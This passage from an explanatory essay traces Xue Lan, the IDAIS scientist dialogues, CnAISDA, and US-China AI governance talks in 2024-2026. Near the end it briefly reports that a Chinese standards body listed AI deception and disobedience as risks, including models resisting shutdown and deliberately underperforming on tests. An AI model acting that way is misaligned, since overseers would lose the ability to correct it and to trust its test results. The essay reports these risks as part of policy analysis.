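Their most demanding proposal was that governments and developers should jointly set cyber capability thresholds that would trigger pre-release testing and a delay, and codify them "through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The delay, which need not be permanent, would give defenders time to repair the weaknesses a model can find. It matters most for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released. This was firmer than the position in Venice, where the statement said states "could" require approval before release. The signatories gave the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination, but did not explain whether the compact would be a treaty, a set of national laws or a contract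 with companies. They also wanted the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to evaluate models. That is easier to arrange than an international inspectorate, but it leaves each country to decide whether to believe the others' results. It remains unconfirmed whether Xue signed.

### Xue's account: from consensus to institutions

Xue argued in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (2026), an article on the state of global AI governance, that in 2026 the world had moved from forming a consensus to building institutions. Countries no longer argued about whether to govern AI, he wrote, but about who defines the rules and how to enforce them. The Shandong broadcaster's news service, 闪电新闻, published the article on 8 October.

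He based this on the year's events. In February, 89 countries and two international organisations signed the declaration of the AI summit in India. In May, the Chinese and American presidents agreed to start talks on AI between their governments. In July, the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and the World AI Cooperation Organization was founded in Shanghai. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed such an organisation at the 2025 World AI Conference, and Concordia AI found the plans too vague to judge at the time. By October 2026 the organisation had, by Xue's count, 29 founding members and eight newer ones.

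This is good evidence that governments were creating places to talk, but much weaker evidence of enforcement, because Xue's account of these events includes no requirement that developers register models or submit safety cases. He wrote that the results of every existing mechanism had been disappointing: the United Nations has legitimacy but acts slowly, the summits set agendas but bind nobody, and self-regulation by companies is flexible but involves no accountability to the public. He had recommended self-regulation as one of his remedies in March 2024, so he had apparently become more sceptical of it.

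He was also pessimistic about the separation that the Venice group had asked for. National safety institutes had lined up by political bloc, he wrote, and export controls and limits on exchanges had disrupted joint research. Countries tested models by different methods and did not recognise one another's results, so a model could be judged safe under one system and dangerous under another. He called this lack of coordination a matter of survival now that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could find large-scale security weaknesses without help. He put much of the blame on countries that treat AI as a race for technological supremacy, and he presented China's proposals as the answer. As a government adviser writing for a state broadcaster, he was unlikely to spread the blame more evenly. He also criticised the European Union for postponing some of its own rules.

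Xue wanted the new organisation to start with mutual recognition of safety tests and training in the use of open-source models. He considered mutual recognition the area with the most agreement, and thought its political sensitivity was manageable. He wanted the first working groups to deal with weapons of mass destruction, AI attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control. He expected the Chinese and American governments to begin with a system for notifying each other of risks from advanced models. He had suggested writing red lines into technical standards in his August television conversation with 第一财经. In October he proposed leaving technical standards mainly to international standards bodies and national research institutes, and asked how the United Nations would recognise what they produced.

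Much of this matches the statements he signed. The Venice group had also asked for mutual recognition, incident reporting and scientific cooperation protected from rivalry. But Xue's October article is almost entirely about what states and international bodies should do. He did not ask developers to prove that their models are safe, independent experts to approve a release, or governments to close their markets to countries that fail an audit.

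## How Chinese participation was read abroad, 2024 to 2026

Foreign commentators have mostly paid more attention to the Chinese signatories of the IDAIS statements than to the statements' content. Some took the signatures as a sign that rival powers could still cooperate on AI. Others doubted that Chinese experts meant the same thing by "safety", or objected to American politicians listening to them.

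### The Cold War parallel, 2024

The Financial Times saw the Beijing statement in March 2024 and opened its article by reporting a "stark warning" that AI required global cooperation like the Cold War effort to avoid a nuclear conflict. Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* reproduces that opening. The signatories had made the comparison themselves, but to support the narrow point that rivals had once worked together against a shared danger. At the top of a news story, the comparison suggests that each scientist spoke for one of two blocs, although Xue and the others spoke only for themselves.

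Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024) quoted Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who had attended and found "remarkable agreement" on safety and the red lines. But people who accept an invitation to discuss catastrophic risks from AI are probably more worried about them than their colleagues, so the agreement at the meeting does not show how common these views were in China or the West.

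Writing about the Venice meeting that September, Meaghan Tobin of the New York Times more modestly called the dialogues "a rare venue for engagement between Chinese and Western scientists" during a tense technological competition. A month later, some analysts were already basing advice to governments on Chinese interest in safety. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) urged the British foreign secretary, David Lammy, to raise AI safety in Beijing as one of the few subjects on which the two countries could cooperate.

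### Carnegie on the founding of CnAISDA, June 2025

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and two colleagues then investigated what the Chinese experts had done with these ideas at home. Their paper, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Communist Party documents. They credited Xue and a few fellow policy entrepreneurs with good connections in Beijing and abroad with creating CnAISDA.

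In their account, the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute took hold after Britain and the United States announced their own at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. At a Beijing conference the following June, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject. In July 2024 the Party's leadership adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". Rival groups then set up institutions in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that purported to represent the Chinese institute.

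CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI and research groups under the industry ministry, so the government did not have to choose among them. Xue's institute, I-AIIG, hosted the launch with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which helped host the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai five months later.

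CnAISDA's launch document contains the best evidence that others adopted IDAIS language. CnAISDA called for scientific consensus on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. It also wanted the international community to know about the most advanced AI systems and to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading and operating. The Beijing signatories had given the same two reasons, in the same order, for registering models. Xue and Yao belong to both groups, so the Beijing statement was very probably one of the sources. This is an inference from the wording, because the excerpt Carnegie published refers only to "various consensuses formed within the scientific community".

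The Chinese version is softer because it has only 预警, "early warning", where the English has "early warning thresholds". Somebody has to set a threshold, and a developer can cross it, but a warning doesn't oblige anyone to act. Singer and colleagues noticed a similar difference in the association's name, which puts safety before development in English and after it in Chinese.

Their description of international ideas spreading into China is persuasive, but ideas probably also travelled the other way. By their own account, Xue was the lead drafter of a July 2024 paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good. The Venice group used the phrase in the title of its statement two months later. Others may have suggested the title, but Xue clearly did more than pass on foreign ideas. The Chinese signatories also didn't simply accept what their Western colleagues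 told them. In the article that introduced CnAISDA to English readers, Fu Ying challenged Yoshua Bengio's warnings about open-source AI. She conceded that open models might be easier to misuse, but argued that outsiders could also find their faults more easily.

Singer and colleagues were cautious about how much power CnAISDA had. It appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had more than 100 employees and £50 million a year. CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad, and it showed few signs of testing Chinese models. They thought China's leaders probably supported it mostly because they wanted to take part in global discussions, while their priority at home was economic growth.

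They did see hints of influence among senior leaders. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's senior policymaking body, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and proposed systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Even so, they thought it unclear whether CnAISDA could change Chinese policy.

The study's three investigators suggested the World AI Conference that July as an early test, but nothing announced there imposed a binding duty on any Chinese developer. One of them, Oliver Guest, had also written advice with Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum on running such dialogues, so the study was not entirely an outsider's view. It is more credible because the investigators are frank about CnAISDA's weaknesses.

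### Two meanings of "AI safety", July 2025

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, thought Western researchers were too quick to see common ground. Colville's examples included Singer, who had found "a surprising consensus" among Chinese and foreign developers after 17 Chinese companies signed a safety pledge in December 2024. Colville argued that the Chinese authorities' term for AI safety, 人工智能安全, also covers political control.

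The main evidence is a set of standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China released in March 2025. Developers must write at least 2,000 test questions, update them every month and guard against 31 kinds of risk. Some of these risks are familiar abroad, but violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first. In sample questions that one of the drafting bodies helped to write, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies behind the pledge had contributed to the standards.

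Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's model recommended some but also promoted official initiatives.

A model could pass political questions like these and still help someone make a pathogen, or fail them for discussing Taiwan freely even though it was harmless by the standards of the Beijing red lines. A Chinese promise to make AI "safe" therefore means little until someone specifies which dangers it covers.

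But Colville's evidence consists of company pledges, technical standards and chatbot answers, not IDAIS texts. The closest link is Zhipu, whose founder, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing statement. Colville got an answer from Zhipu's model that Taiwan had had no "democratization process". That answer shows what a company has to do to operate in China, not that Zhang was insincere about biological weapons. The IDAIS signatories also left less room for misunderstanding than the companies did, because they named specific dangers in their red lines. Colville accepted that scientists on both sides were right to talk about catastrophic risks.

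Colville also argues that the Party wants AI as a source of national strength, and that its goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do. This argument applies more directly to Xue. He can sign a request for strict oversight of developers, and he can raise the matter in private if Beijing ignores it, but he can hardly campaign against the government he advises.

### Bernie Sanders's panel, April 2026

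Xue became a target in American politics when Senator Bernie Sanders invited him to a public discussion of AI's dangers on 29 April 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), the panel lasted about 75 minutes and was broadcast live from the Capitol. Xue and Zeng Yi joined online from China. The other guests were Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal.

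Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes a transcript in which Xue is asked whether countries have dealt with AI effectively. He said they had tried, but "not enough". He blamed the speed of technology and geopolitical rivalry, as he had in March 2024, and also the great uncertainty about the risks.

He also wanted to correct what he called the "inaccurate narrative" that the United States and China are in an AI race. He argued that a disruptive invention could come from somewhere else, so the real race is a global one to build the best model that is also safe and reliable. A global race would still put pressure on companies to hurry, because a company that fears a rival in a third country has the same reason to cut its testing short.

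His argument for cooperation was stronger. "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," he told Sanders, and he suggested that scientists develop safety standards, technology and protocols together. He also wanted the two countries to help poorer ones get access to AI. A dangerous model can harm people far from where a company built it, so each government has a selfish interest in the other's precautions, even if the two are racing.

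Xue said the Chinese government regulates quickly, accepts some gaps and corrects them later. He said officials and companies should stop playing "cat and mouse", and the state should avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public. He admitted that the system had weaknesses. This approach is very different from the burden of proof he had endorsed in Beijing.

Broadband Breakfast reported that all four panellists thought prominent warnings of human extinction were not overstated. In the transcript, only Tegmark, Zeng and Krueger answer that question; Sanders asked Xue about international cooperation instead. Zeng named Xue as a fellow supporter of a statement calling for a stop to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That suggests Xue takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't show how likely he thinks extinction is.

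The criticism began before anyone had spoken. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, posted that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns but found them overstated, and he objected to discussing them with "foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party". Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, noted that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus. He accused Sanders of offering China a say in American policy while China shut American companies out.

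The critics objected to the panel. None of their published remarks mentioned the IDAIS statements or disputed anything in them. Sobolik's principle would also count against the dialogues, since it rules out the conversation whatever the participants conclude. Harrigan's complaint applies less well to the dialogues. Fox News called Xue and Zeng "officials", but Xue's government posts are advisory, and neither the panel nor an IDAIS meeting can write an American rule.

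Sanders replied that if "President Trump can sit down with President Xi", then leading scientists from the two countries could do the same. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) also quotes him as saying that competition did not rule out cooperation on making AI safe. The comparison is imperfect, because Trump negotiates for the United States and can demand something in return. It still answers Sobolik well, because scientists cannot make concessions and so give away less than a president might.

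After the event, the Washington Post published an editorial that called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy.

### MIRI's list of promising signs, 2026

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to agree to halt the development of superintelligence, drew a much more hopeful conclusion from the same panel. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo last updated in October, collects statements by Chinese leaders, diplomats and experts as signs that China is willing to coordinate on AI.

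MIRI counts Xue, Zeng and Yao among the leaders of CnAISDA and writes that all three have expressed concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI. It quotes explicit warnings from Zeng and Yao, but its only quotation from Xue is his complaint to Sanders that international efforts are fragmented, which is a concern about diplomacy rather than deadly AI. MIRI also has him referring to regional and bilateral "agreements", where Pekingnology's transcript has "initiatives", a weaker word. The *Science* article that Xue co-wrote, with its warning of an irreversible loss of human control, would have been better evidence of his concern.

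Official statements matter more than an adviser's. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, much as the Politburo had the year before. In September China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI listed deception and disobedience by AI models among the risks, and covered reports of models that resisted shutdown or deliberately did badly on tests. This weakens Colville's case somewhat, because Chinese standard-setters are now clearly concerned with more than political control.

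However, governments can warn about a danger without accepting limits on themselves. The memo includes no statement that China would accept foreign inspection of its AI companies, which a halt to superintelligence would probably require. MIRI has good evidence that Chinese leaders would discuss an agreement, but not that they would sign a strict one.

### Did the dialogues influence governments?

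Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, two weeks after the Sanders panel. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reports that they signed nothing. When journalists asked what guardrails he meant, Trump answered, "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". Xue later said that the two presidents agreed at this summit to start government talks.

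Their meeting in Washington in September produced more. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials had already discussed AI during trade consultations. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) says it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

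The White House announced that the United States and China would both call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still uses "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthrough, though some experts valued the working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating.

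Bessent had objected to Sanders's guests in April, but by November he was promoting the new dialogue. He expected the two governments to share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two positions are largely compatible, since he could prefer talks between governments to a senator's panel, and he still wanted American companies to keep their lead.

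When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more communication about AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent afterwards announced an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Xinhua's summary doesn't mention military decisions, so the evidence for that agreement is mainly Bessent's word. Neither report mentions a session of the AI dialogue, which the governments had planned for November.

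Some of these results look like things the IDAIS signatories had asked for, but each has another plausible origin.

| Official result or aim in 2026 | Closest IDAIS request | Another plausible origin |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for AI incidents | Venice: national authorities with a joint plan for severe incidents | The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow |
| Shared methods for testing models | Venice: mutual recognition and research on verification | The work of national AI safety institutes since 2023 |
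| AI under human control | Shanghai: research and red lines to prevent loss of control | China's 2021 ethical norms for AI |
| Human involvement in military decisions | None in the five red lines | Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons |

A committee that Xue chaired published the 2021 norms two years before the first dialogue, and they already demanded that AI always remain under human control. The resemblance between Xi's speeches and the IDAIS statements on this point can therefore be misleading. If Xue had any part in putting that phrase into the speeches, he could have done so without IDAIS.

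The timing also counts against the idea that the IDAIS statements led directly to government talks on AI between the US and China. Biden and Xi agreed to hold those talks when they met in November 2023, only two weeks after the Ditchley statement came out, which left it little time to affect the summit. The Diplomat (2024) reported that by January 2024 officials expected the first session that spring. Xue had not yet signed an IDAIS statement at that point.

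China also had its own reasons to want talks. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* argued that Beijing feared American companies would develop powerful tools for cyberattacks and deny China access to them, leaving its networks exposed. A government with that fear would want to discuss cyberattacks whether or not scientists had met at Ditchley Park.

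The scientists' briefings in Beijing and Shanghai may still have helped Chinese officials understand what to ask for. Zhang Ya-Qin's claim of influence is unsupported. Better evidence would be an official citing a statement, or a government adopting one of its more unusual demands, such as safety cases or closing markets to countries that fail an audit. The official accounts of the 2026 talks contain neither. The clearest trace of influence remains the CnAISDA launch document, in which the signatories were largely repeating their own earlier positions.
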